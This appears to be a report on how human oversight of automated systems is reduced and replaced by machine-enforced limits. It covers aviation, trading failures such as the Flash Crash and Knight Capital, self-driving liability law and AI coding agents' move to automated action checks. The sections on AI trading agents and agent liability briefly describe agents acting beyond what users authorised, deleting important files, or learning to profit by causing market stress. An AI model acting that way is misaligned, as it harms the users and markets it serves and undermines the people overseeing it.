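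NASA's research gives some support to both sides. According to Werfelman (2018), NASA concluded that human pilots were critical to recovering from abnormal conditions, but also that their adaptability helped them recover safely "even in" single-pilot operations. Both sides have interests at stake, jobs for the unions and sales for the makers, but McLucas and colleagues warned in 1981 against explaining either side's position by its interests alone. The unions' main safety points also overlap with EASA's list.

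Manufacturers reply that technology can do the second pilot's work and that they would introduce it gradually. *Single-pilot airline operations* (Harris, 2023) reports that Airbus has said it is developing the technology and has suggested its A350 freighter as a candidate. A Boeing research executive expected cargo flights to come first and thought passengers would not accept single-pilot flights for a "couple of decades". Embraer said it would offer single-pilot capability by 2025, but airlines still fly its jets with two pilots. An Airbus A350 has also taxied, taken off and landed itself while two pilots kept their hands just above the controls (photograph in FLYER).

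Harris estimates that removing one pilot would save a few per cent of the cost of a flight, before counting the cost of extra support on the ground. If each flight needed its own remote helper, the airline would only have moved the second pilot's job to the ground. Waymo has about one remote worker on duty for every 40 cars, but its cars can stop when they need help, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

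In an October 2026 survey by the European Cockpit Association, nearly 77% of the European airline pilots who answered said they had experienced a microsleep in the cockpit in the previous four weeks, according to Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*. About 7,200 pilots responded, according to Daleo (2026), in *Survey*. Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, but if microsleeps are anywhere near that common, a plane with only one pilot would sometimes have nobody awake at the controls. Advocates of automation could point out that these flights landed safely, though each had a second pilot aboard.

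For 40 years the FAA let some owners fly Cessna Citation 500-series business jets with one pilot, although it had certified the aircraft for two. It ended this exemption in September 2026, affecting about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions. These are older jets, so the decision is weak evidence about cockpits designed for one pilot, but it does show that an exemption can last for decades while pilots break its conditions.

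### Emergency landing without a pilot

Some small aircraft can already finish a flight without a pilot's help. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button to start an emergency landing system, which can also start itself when it detects that nobody is responding. The system chooses a suitable airport, flies the aircraft there and lands it. In December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air landed itself near Denver after losing cabin pressure, apparently the first use of such a system in a real emergency. The two pilots aboard chose to leave the system in control.

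Emergency autoland takes over when the pilot can no longer fly, which reverses the usual arrangement. It can also be much less reliable than a system for routine flights and still be worth using. A hypothetical system that crashed on one landing in 100 would be unacceptable for routine flights, but it would save nearly everyone in an aircraft that no one else aboard could fly.

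## Algorithmic trading: autonomy at machine speed

A trading program leaves people far less time to step in than an autopilot at cruising altitude. It can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first, so a firm that approved each trade would lose most of the benefit of using it. Financial firms stopped approving individual trades because their competitors were faster, not because anyone had shown that the programs were safe. Most of the main controls came later, several after accidents.

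### From the trading floor to the server

In the early 1970s, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled every order. Each stock had a "specialist", a dealer who matched buyers with sellers and traded when one side was missing. In 1976 the exchange introduced a system that sent small orders electronically to the specialist's post, where a person still carried them out.

By the 1980s, large investors were using program trading, in which computers prepare and send orders for a basket of shares at once. Some used portfolio insurance, which limited their losses by selling stock index futures (contracts that track the market) as prices fell. This could work for one investor, but when many did it together, their sales pushed prices down, which required more sales. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. A presidential task force put much of the blame on portfolio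 insurance, though economists still dispute how much it mattered, because markets in countries with little program trading also fell steeply. In 1988 American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall.

Computers then took over more of the work of trading. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) gives the example of a pension fund that wants 30,000 IBM shares and might once have hired a floor broker to buy a few at a time through the day, to avoid driving up the price. An algorithm can do this more cheaply. The paper estimates that such algorithms went from almost none of US trading volume in the late 1990s to about a third a decade later. The NYSE received about 35 electronic messages a minute for the average large company's stock in early 2001, and about 250, or more than four a second, by the end of 2005.

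High-frequency trading firms went further and let software decide what to trade as well as how. They trade on their own account, often hold a position for only seconds, and try to end the day with almost no open positions. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted that estimates of their share of US stock trading volume were typically 50% or higher. Later estimates have mostly stayed near half.

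Speed matters so much because an offer to trade can go out of date. Suppose a dealer is offering shares at $10.00 when news arrives that makes them worth $10.05. If somebody else reacts before the dealer withdraws the offer, they buy the shares and the dealer loses five cents on each. A dealer that waited for a person to approve every price change would nearly always be too late. In most jobs, checking a machine's work costs the reviewer's wages, but here the dealer would also lose money to competitors.

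### Did automation make trading cheaper?

Trading became cheaper as algorithms spread. Algorithms may have lowered the cost, but cheap trading could also have attracted them. Hendershott and colleagues used the NYSE's staged switch to automated quotes in 2003 to separate the two explanations. Until then, clerks typed in changes to the best available prices by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange automated quotes for six stocks on 29 January, added more than 200 stocks over the next two months and finished on 27 May. Quicker quotes make algorithms more useful, and message traffic in the largest stocks rose by about half.

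For several months, some stocks had automated quotes while others did not yet have them. Hendershott and colleagues compared the two groups day by day across 1,082 stocks, which removed the effect of anything that moved the whole market. They measured trading cost by the effective half-spread, the gap between the price a trader gets and the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices.

In the largest companies' stocks, automated quotes cut this cost by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with an average cost of about 3.7 over 2001–2005. A trader dealing in $1 million of shares would save about $17 out of $370, a tiny amount that becomes large when added up across a whole market. The firms supplying the quotes also kept part of the gain. They lost less to better-informed traders, probably because algorithms can withdraw outdated offers quickly, and they earned more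 per trade.

The study found no reliable effect on smaller companies' stocks, perhaps because most of them switched on the last date, which left little to compare. The exchange also chose some stocks to switch early because their specialists liked new technology, although those stocks didn't otherwise differ much after adjusting for size and activity. The study is good evidence that automation lowers costs on ordinary days, but it covered only eight months of them, so it can't show much about rare disasters. A firm deciding whether to automate sees the savings long before any disaster.

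### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little over half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together and, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, released their findings on 30 September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account and analyses every trade in the E-mini, a future that tracks the S&P 500 share index, on that day and the three days before it.

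| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund group starts an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The algorithm sells about 35,000 of them as the price falls |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes after five seconds; the price steadies and then recovers |
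| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to where it was before the drop |

The E-mini lost more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before the pause. At its lowest point the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%.

The fund's algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale took. Under this rule, high volume counts as a sign that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of the volume came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts among themselves. In the last 14 seconds before the pause, according to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

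A simple model shows how the two kinds of algorithm could feed each other. Suppose that unrelated trading comes to *B* contracts a minute, that the fund's algorithm sells *S*, and that each contract it sells changes hands *m* times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Total volume is then *B* + *mS*, and the algorithm sells 9% of that in the next minute. If its selling settles down, it does so where

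*S* = 0.09 × (*B* + *mS*), so *S* = 0.09*B* / (1 − 0.09*m*)

If each contract changes hands once, the algorithm sells at about 10% of *B*. If each changes hands five times, it sells at about 16%, which is roughly 65% faster with no more real buyers. Above about 11 times, its selling grows every minute without leveling off. The rule does not include price, so a falling price could not slow the selling.

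Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not panic during the crash. The study looked at the 16 most active accounts among those that normally bought and sold throughout the day without building up large positions. These accounts had handled about 34% of E-mini volume in the three days before the crash. The second-by-second relationship between their buying and selling and the price did not change when the market fell. However, their usual behaviour included getting rid of contracts quickly, and as the price fell further shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier.

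These accounts also could not have absorbed the sale. Over the four days, they and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, and the fund wanted to sell 75,000. The market could have fallen as it did without any program malfunctioning, because each program followed its own rule and nobody had tested the rules together on a bad day.

The explanation for the crash is still partly in dispute. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, said the fund was hedging in good faith, that bad news from Europe had already unsettled investors and that its controls had worked as designed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year.

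The trading pause is the least disputed part of the Flash Crash. The exchange's software triggered it after calculating that a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price too far. For five seconds traders could place, change or cancel orders, but nothing could trade, and then an auction set a new price. That was too short for people to discuss what to do, but long enough for buyers to return. An advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Markets have an advantage over aircraft here because an exchange can stop trading.

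### Knight Capital

Unlike the Flash Crash, Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 arose within a single firm. Knight, a broker, handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to software that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had abandoned in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

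In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join an NYSE programme for small investors. The new code reused the flag (an on/off setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would activate only the new code. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

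From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete.

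Knight's staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. That left the old code on those servers too, and more incoming orders activated it.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Within days it needed a rescue from outside investors, and it merged with another trading firm the next year.

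Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions, bought and sold, totalled $6.65 billion and grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router in about a second. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing at the opening but could not quickly tell where it came from.

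The law also required Knight to have better controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010 and fully in force by the end of November 2011, requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or are plainly mistaken. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm and concluded that it complied. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and it did not cover what would happen if the router itself went wrong.

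Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't look for similar gaps elsewhere. It paid a $12 million penalty for breaking the rule, in the first case the SEC brought under it (SEC (2013)).

### Limits that machines enforce

People still supervise automated trading, but mostly in advance. They decide how much a program may buy, how far from the market price it may trade and how much the firm can afford to lose. An automated check then compares every order with these limits and blocks any that break them.

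| Control | What it does | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Halt US share trading if the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day (the current levels) | 1988, after the 1987 crash |
| Market access rule | Makes brokers block orders that are plainly wrong or exceed preset limits | 2010; proposed before the Flash Crash |
| Limit up-limit down | Stops trades in a share outside a moving price band, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays stuck at the edge | 2012, after the Flash Crash |
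| Regulation SCI | Makes exchanges and other central systems test their technology, plan for failures and report them | 2014, after failures at exchanges and at Knight |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Make firms test algorithms before use, monitor them live and be able to cancel all their orders at once | In force from 2018 |

A position limit helps even when nobody knows how reliable the program is, because it reduces the loss from each error. If a program can hold at most $2 million of shares and their price moves 10% against the firm, the firm loses $200,000, whereas Knight lost about 2,300 times as much. The $200,000 loss is the same whether the fault was old code, a bad forecast or a typing mistake.

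The price band does a similar job for the market. For most large companies' shares, the band during the main part of the trading day extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If it had applied in May 2010, it would have prevented trades 60% away from the recent price.

A firm's own limits can't prevent a crash like that one, because firms can all sell at once while each stays within its limits, so exchanges also need circuit breakers and price bands. Regulation SCI also leaves a gap because it generally does not cover a broker's internal trading systems, such as Knight's router.

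EU rules require "kill functionality", usually known as a kill switch, which can cancel every order at once. A person or system still has to decide to use it. At Knight, staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system and spent 45 minutes trying to repair theirs instead. The EU rules therefore also require live monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Alerts help only if someone acts on them, which Citigroup later failed to do.

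### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed the value into the box for the number of units and created an order for $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended size. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes what happened to the order.

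| Step | Amount stopped | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Order entered | – | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Confirmation box showing the total; the trader clicks "OK" | Nothing | $196 billion |
| Further blocks as orders enter the trading algorithm | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |

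Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest of the order, 14 minutes after entering it. A broad index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The automated limits stopped about 94% of the mistaken order by value. The two approval prompts, which relied on human judgement, did much worse. The first was a pop-up box containing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, and the trader could override the rest together without reading them, which the trader did. The next box gave the total, $196 billion, and the trader approved that too.

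The monitoring teams did no better. The team that usually monitored Citigroup's own orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier because staff were on leave, and that desk did not pass on 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 notices of suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and got no reply.

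Some limits failed because Citigroup had set them too high, and others were missing. It allowed up to $2 billion for each stock in a basket, a limit it later cut to $250 million. It had no hard limit on a basket's total value in London, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. The PRA concluded that a similar block would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup also tested its systems one at a time, so it never checked what would happen when a mistake passed from one to the next. The regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

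Luckily, the trading algorithm spread its sales through the day. If it had traded as fast as Knight's router, the trader would have had much less time to notice. Even at its slower pace, it sold shares worth about 24 times the intended order.

We can learn little from this one incident about how often limits fail. When a limit blocks a mistaken order completely, nobody writes a public report about it, so the published cases are nearly all failures. But we can compare how several checks handled the same mistake, and the ones that nobody could click through were the most effective. Developers of coding agents have also begun to replace some approval prompts with automated checks.

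### AI agents that trade

Older trading algorithms follow rules or models that a firm builds for a particular job. An AI agent can take a general instruction, such as "keep my savings safe but buy when prices dip", and work out for itself what to do. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, discussed agents in the generative AI section of its annual oversight report for 2026 (FINRA (2025)). It warned that agents might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended or authorised, and take so many steps that it would be hard to trace how they reached a result.

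FINRA addressed AI agents again on 27 January 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision assumes. The oversight report also covers logging prompts and outputs, recording the model version used, and having people review results, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The FINRA publications describe risks and good practice and do not create new rules.

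Some existing rules already apply to AI agents. Under the market access rule, a broker must check the size and price of orders that customers direct themselves through its connection, whether a person, a conventional algorithm or an AI agent chose the trade. These checks should stop an agent from repeating Citigroup's mistake. They would not stop an agent that misunderstood its owner and spent the owner's savings on unsuitable shares, because small, correctly priced orders would pass.

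Agents could also make interactions between algorithms harder to foresee. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. Firms using portfolio insurance sold together in the 1987 crash, but their selling rule was simple enough for outsiders to work out.

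Small investors can now use AI trading tools. In July 2026 American lawmakers questioned the SEC about the safety of these tools after the brokerage Robinhood launched its own, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). A small investor who lets an agent trade has to manage the risk to one account, as a trading firm's risk department does for thousands. The simplest limit is to give the agent a separate account that can't borrow and holds only money the owner can afford to lose.

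## Who is liable: Level 3 cars, Britain's self-driving law and AI agents

A separate account limits how much a trading agent can lose, but somebody still has to bear the loss. A person who supervises a machine is easy to blame, as Tesla's drivers have found. Blaming the driver stops being fair once the driver is allowed to look away, so a company that sells a car that allows this has to settle who is responsible while the car drives itself.

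### Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz sold a level 3 system called Drive Pilot as an option on two luxury saloons, the S-Class and the electric EQS. While it was driving, the person at the wheel could read, work or watch a film, but had to take over when the car asked. In the United States it worked only on certain freeways in California and Nevada, in conditions such as heavy daytime traffic, according to Fortune (2024). Mercedes told Carscoops that the top speed there was 37 mph. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) describes a faster version for Germany that could reach 95 km/h (59 mph) on any Autobahn under certain conditions and cost at least 5,950 euros.

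If the driver ignored increasingly urgent prompts, the car braked to a stop with its hazard lights on. It had to be able to stop even if a part failed while nobody was watching the road, so Mercedes duplicated important systems such as the steering and brakes.

In March 2022 the magazine Road & Track reported that Mercedes would accept "full legal responsibility" whenever Drive Pilot was active. Nelson and Niehaus (2022), two American lawyers, called this commitment "practically illusory" for American consumers and insurers. WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology* describes a narrower promise to accept liability for crashes caused by technical malfunctions. In a 2024 account that mainly concerns German law, Mercedes-Benz says that liability depends on the case. The driver and the car's keeper are liable if the driver was careless, and the manufacturer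 may be liable if the product was defective. It adds that the same applies to conventional cars.

The difference would matter if, say, a driver watching a film responded too slowly, the car stopped in its lane and another vehicle hit it. Nothing would have malfunctioned, so Mercedes would pay under the broad promise but perhaps not under the narrow one.

Even the broad promise might have cost Mercedes little. Suppose an owner uses Drive Pilot for 2,000 miles a year (100 hours at an average of 20 mph). At human drivers' rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, that would mean about 0.0015 injuries a year. If each injury cost Mercedes $100,000 (an invented figure), the promise would cost about $150 a year per car. A jury might award far more against a rich company than against a driver, but ordinary claims would have cost little compared with the price of Drive Pilot.

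### Why level 3 stayed small

Drive Pilot seems to have sold poorly. By April 2024, about four months after sales began, California's DMV knew of one sale in the state. Mercedes would not confirm any numbers, and this early figure leaves out Nevada and Germany. In January 2026, Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported that Mercedes had dropped the system for the time being. According to Heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, it will almost certainly not return in this generation of the S-Class.

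Heise online attributes the weak demand to the speed limit, the many other restrictions and the need to take over within seconds. The option's value depends heavily on how often a driver can use it. Over five years, a German owner who used it for 100 hours a year would pay about 12 euros for each hour of not having to watch the road, compared with about 60 euros at 20 hours a year.

Level 3 cars also need much of the backup hardware of level 4 cars, but lack the main benefit of not needing a driver. A taxi company still has to pay one, and a private owner can't sleep or ride home drunk. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* mentions rising costs and supplier changes as well as limited usefulness.

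Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with a system it calls "Level 2++", which handles city traffic and changes lanes by itself but is still level 2 because the driver stays responsible. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the value of level 3 to customers and the difficulty of certifying it state by state. To make the new system level 3, Mercedes would mainly have to add backup steering, braking and power. It can therefore sell a system that does more, in more places and at lower cost, if it leaves responsibility with the driver.

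This is one manufacturer's experience with a low-speed system, and a faster one might sell better. Mercedes still plans a level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and is testing a level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Mercedes could choose what to promise, but in Britain the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will assign responsibility by law. Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. A car that needs constant watching, whether by a driver or by someone in an operations centre, fails this test however rarely it errs.

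The government authorises a car, or a type of car, for particular places and circumstances. For each authorisation, an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, must make sure that the car keeps passing the test.

| Person's role | Responsible for the driving | Remaining duties |
|---|---|---|
| A driver using driver assistance | The driver | The driver keeps all the usual duties |
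| A "user-in-charge", who could take control but is not driving | The authorised self-driving entity | The user must take over in time when asked, pay tolls and not leave the car parked illegally |
| No user in charge | The authorised self-driving entity | A licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey |

The UK Parliament's act gives the user-in-charge immunity from prosecution for how the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. Users lose this immunity if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself outside its authorised conditions.

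The Act also sets conditions for handing responsibility back to the user. The car must make a request that the user can perceive, allow enough time to take control and keep driving safely in the meantime. The user's immunity ends when that time runs out. But if the user hasn't responded and the car then fails to handle that safely, the user is still immune for what results from that failure. These rules cover much of what Mercedes's promise left unclear.

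The immunity applies to criminal offences. An earlier act, from 2018, covers compensation, as Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*. The insurer pays the injured person promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to work out whether the software or the user caused the crash.

The minister can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if the car breaks a traffic law, stops passing the self-driving test or fails another requirement. If the minister only suspects one of these problems, they can suspend the authorisation temporarily during an inquiry. The minister could also narrow the conditions in which the car may drive itself, much as California barred Waymo from freeways but not city streets.

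Companies must give the regulator the safety information it requires. Withholding it, or giving false or misleading safety information, is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A separate, aggravated offence applies if the missing information would have revealed a risk that later killed or seriously injured someone. The offence of giving misleading information does not require intent, but a company has a defence if it proves it took all reasonable precautions. Under a law like this, the lack of proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators would not by itself have cleared the company.

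### The "careful and competent" driver

The Act requires safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In June 2026 the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* proposed to match this standard rather than exceed it. The standard is already higher than the average driver's. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought it too low, but industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured. A draft United Nations regulation also uses a "competent and careful" standard, and the department wants to avoid adding requirements that other countries lack.

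The department proposes to judge cars by their behaviour, such as how well they anticipate hazards and interact with other road users. Regulators can test this before a car enters service, whereas they could measure a death rate only afterwards. The department assumes that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers are. That is plausible for everyday driving, but a behaviour test could miss a rare, fatal fault. The consultation also cites Waymo's crash record, although the comparison is mostly with average drivers rather than careful ones.

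Most of the Act was not yet in force in late 2026. According to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), the part that lets companies apply for permits to carry passengers took effect on 15 May. Companies running pilots must report safety incidents within 24 hours. Their first permits will last 12 to 18 months, and regulators can suspend or withdraw those permits. CMS, a law firm, expects the full regime to take effect in the second half of 2027.

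Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September. They used ordinary private-hire licences rather than the new permits, so each car has a driver who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout, as Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. At that point no company had completed the first stage of the permit process in London. A driverless service there will also need the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the authority should issue the permits itself. Nobody yet knows how well the Act divides responsibility after a real crash.

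### A liability scale for AI agents

Soder and colleagues, of the think tank interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, propose a similar approach for AI agents, which they sort into five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user is mostly liable for harm. Responsibility starts to move towards developers at levels 3 and 4, and developers bear more of it at level 5, where the agent decides and acts with very little human involvement. Elsewhere they leave responsibility at level 3 with the user, so the boundary is not settled. They count both the company that trains the model and the one that builds the software around it as developers, because a victim could not easily tell which was at fault.

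The levels are meant to help courts decide negligence cases, which depend on whether someone took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. Users can stop a wrong payment if they review every one, but not if they give the agent a goal and leave it running overnight. Soder and colleagues suggest that strict liability, under which the victim need not prove carelessness, might be appropriate for level 5 agents.

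They hope developers would add more controls, such as approval prompts for payments, to reduce their liability. But developers could also add prompts just to shift the blame. An agent's user could approve a long list of actions without reading it, as Citigroup's trader did with the pop-up warnings. Mercedes's move from Level 3 to "Level 2++" shows that keeping a person formally responsible can be good business.

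A possible remedy, modelled on Britain's rules for handing back control of a car, is to make users responsible for an action they approve only if the approval prompt gives them enough time and information to judge it. Soder and colleagues leave open what the equivalent of a car's takeover request should be for an AI agent.

### When the user chooses the domain

A car's manufacturer knows where its product is supposed to drive itself, and a British regulator will write those conditions into the authorisation. An agent's developer often doesn't know what the agent will do, because the user chooses the task, the tools and the accounts it can reach. Soder and colleagues acknowledge that cars have a more bounded domain, and that agents have no comparable system of authorisation. (Utah's trial of AI prescribing is a narrow exception.)

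Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 actions. One user has it file receipts, where a mistake costs $10, so the expected loss is a tenth of a cent per action. Another has it make large payments, where a mistake costs $1 million, so the expected loss is $100 per action. A developer liable for both would have to charge the second user far more, limit what the agent could do or refuse the work.

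One answer is to make deployers, the people or companies that put an agent to work, responsible for the tools, access and spending limits they choose. American brokers already have a similar duty under the market access rule. The developer could state the conditions in which an agent is fit to work and answer for how it behaves in them. Britain's Act already makes a similar division between responsibility for the driving and responsibility for running the journey.

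This arrangement works best when the deployer is a company that can test an agent, restrict its access and put it through a review process like ExxonMobil's. A consumer is much less able to judge the risk. A developer could also undermine the arrangement by telling users to check everything, which would put them back in the position of a level 2 driver.

Some losses happen only because both the user and the developer made a mistake. For example, an agent asked to tidy an inbox might delete important contracts because the user gave it permission to delete and the developer built an agent that misread the request. Soder and colleagues want neither side to escape liability entirely, since users who were fully protected from it might deploy agents carelessly.

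Soder and colleagues' basic principle, that liability should follow control, therefore still holds after the comparison with cars, but a single scale of autonomy is too simple. Their levels combine an agent's behaviour with its access to tools, although the developer mostly controls the behaviour and the deployer often controls the access. A court would do better to consider the two separately.

### The law that applies now

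An AI agent is not a legal person, so victims have to claim against a person or company. Soder and colleagues expect ordinary negligence law in the United States and product liability law in the European Union to cover agents, but courts have not settled what reasonable care means for them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and some lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a bad investment.

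Contract law is clearer in some respects. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions. A user could therefore have to pay for an agent's unwise purchase.

Companies can also be held liable for what their software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about a chatbot, so it does not bind courts dealing with agents, but its reasoning would apply easily to an AI agent that serves a company's customers.

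A victim may still not know that an agent was involved, or whose it was. Soder and colleagues therefore recommend that developers log agents' decisions and clearly mark the actions agents take.

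## AI coding agents: from approving each action to automated checks

The best public record of people giving AI agents more autonomy comes from coding agents. Programmers adopted agents early, and the companies that sell coding agents can count how often users approve, reject or interrupt an agent's actions. Anthropic has published detailed figures for its coding agent, Claude Code.

When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, a person had to approve each file edit and nearly every command by default. About 18 months later, Anthropic replaced most of those approvals with an automated check.

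| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code, with manual approval as the default |
| By May 2026 | Some users have chosen "auto mode", in which software reviews the agent's actions |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on individual and team plans |
| Late October 2026 | Anthropic begins making it the default in most other Claude apps on those plans |

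In August, large companies and developers who build on Anthropic's models still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

### Users loosened the rules first

Many users had stopped approving actions well before the default changed. Claude Code let them write rules that allowed certain commands without a prompt, click "don't ask again", or turn off all prompts in a "bypass" mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written such a rule. Nearly all of these users appear to have made the rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

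An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent.

That probably explains part of the rise. But the study's figures on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. Some of the rise may also come from people discovering the setting.

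Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic thinks these users have switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input.

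An interruption rate includes only the problems that users noticed, and nobody knows how many they missed. Google's 2013 trial showed that people easily stop watching a machine that works most of the time.

Claude also stops to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. Like the requests that Waymo's cars send to remote workers, these questions help only when the system recognises that it is unsure.

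### Deployment overhang

The median turn length in the February study was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January.

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The length of turns rose smoothly, whereas Anthropic would expect it to jump with each new model if better models alone explained the increase. This suggests that users were slowly making more use of abilities the models already had.

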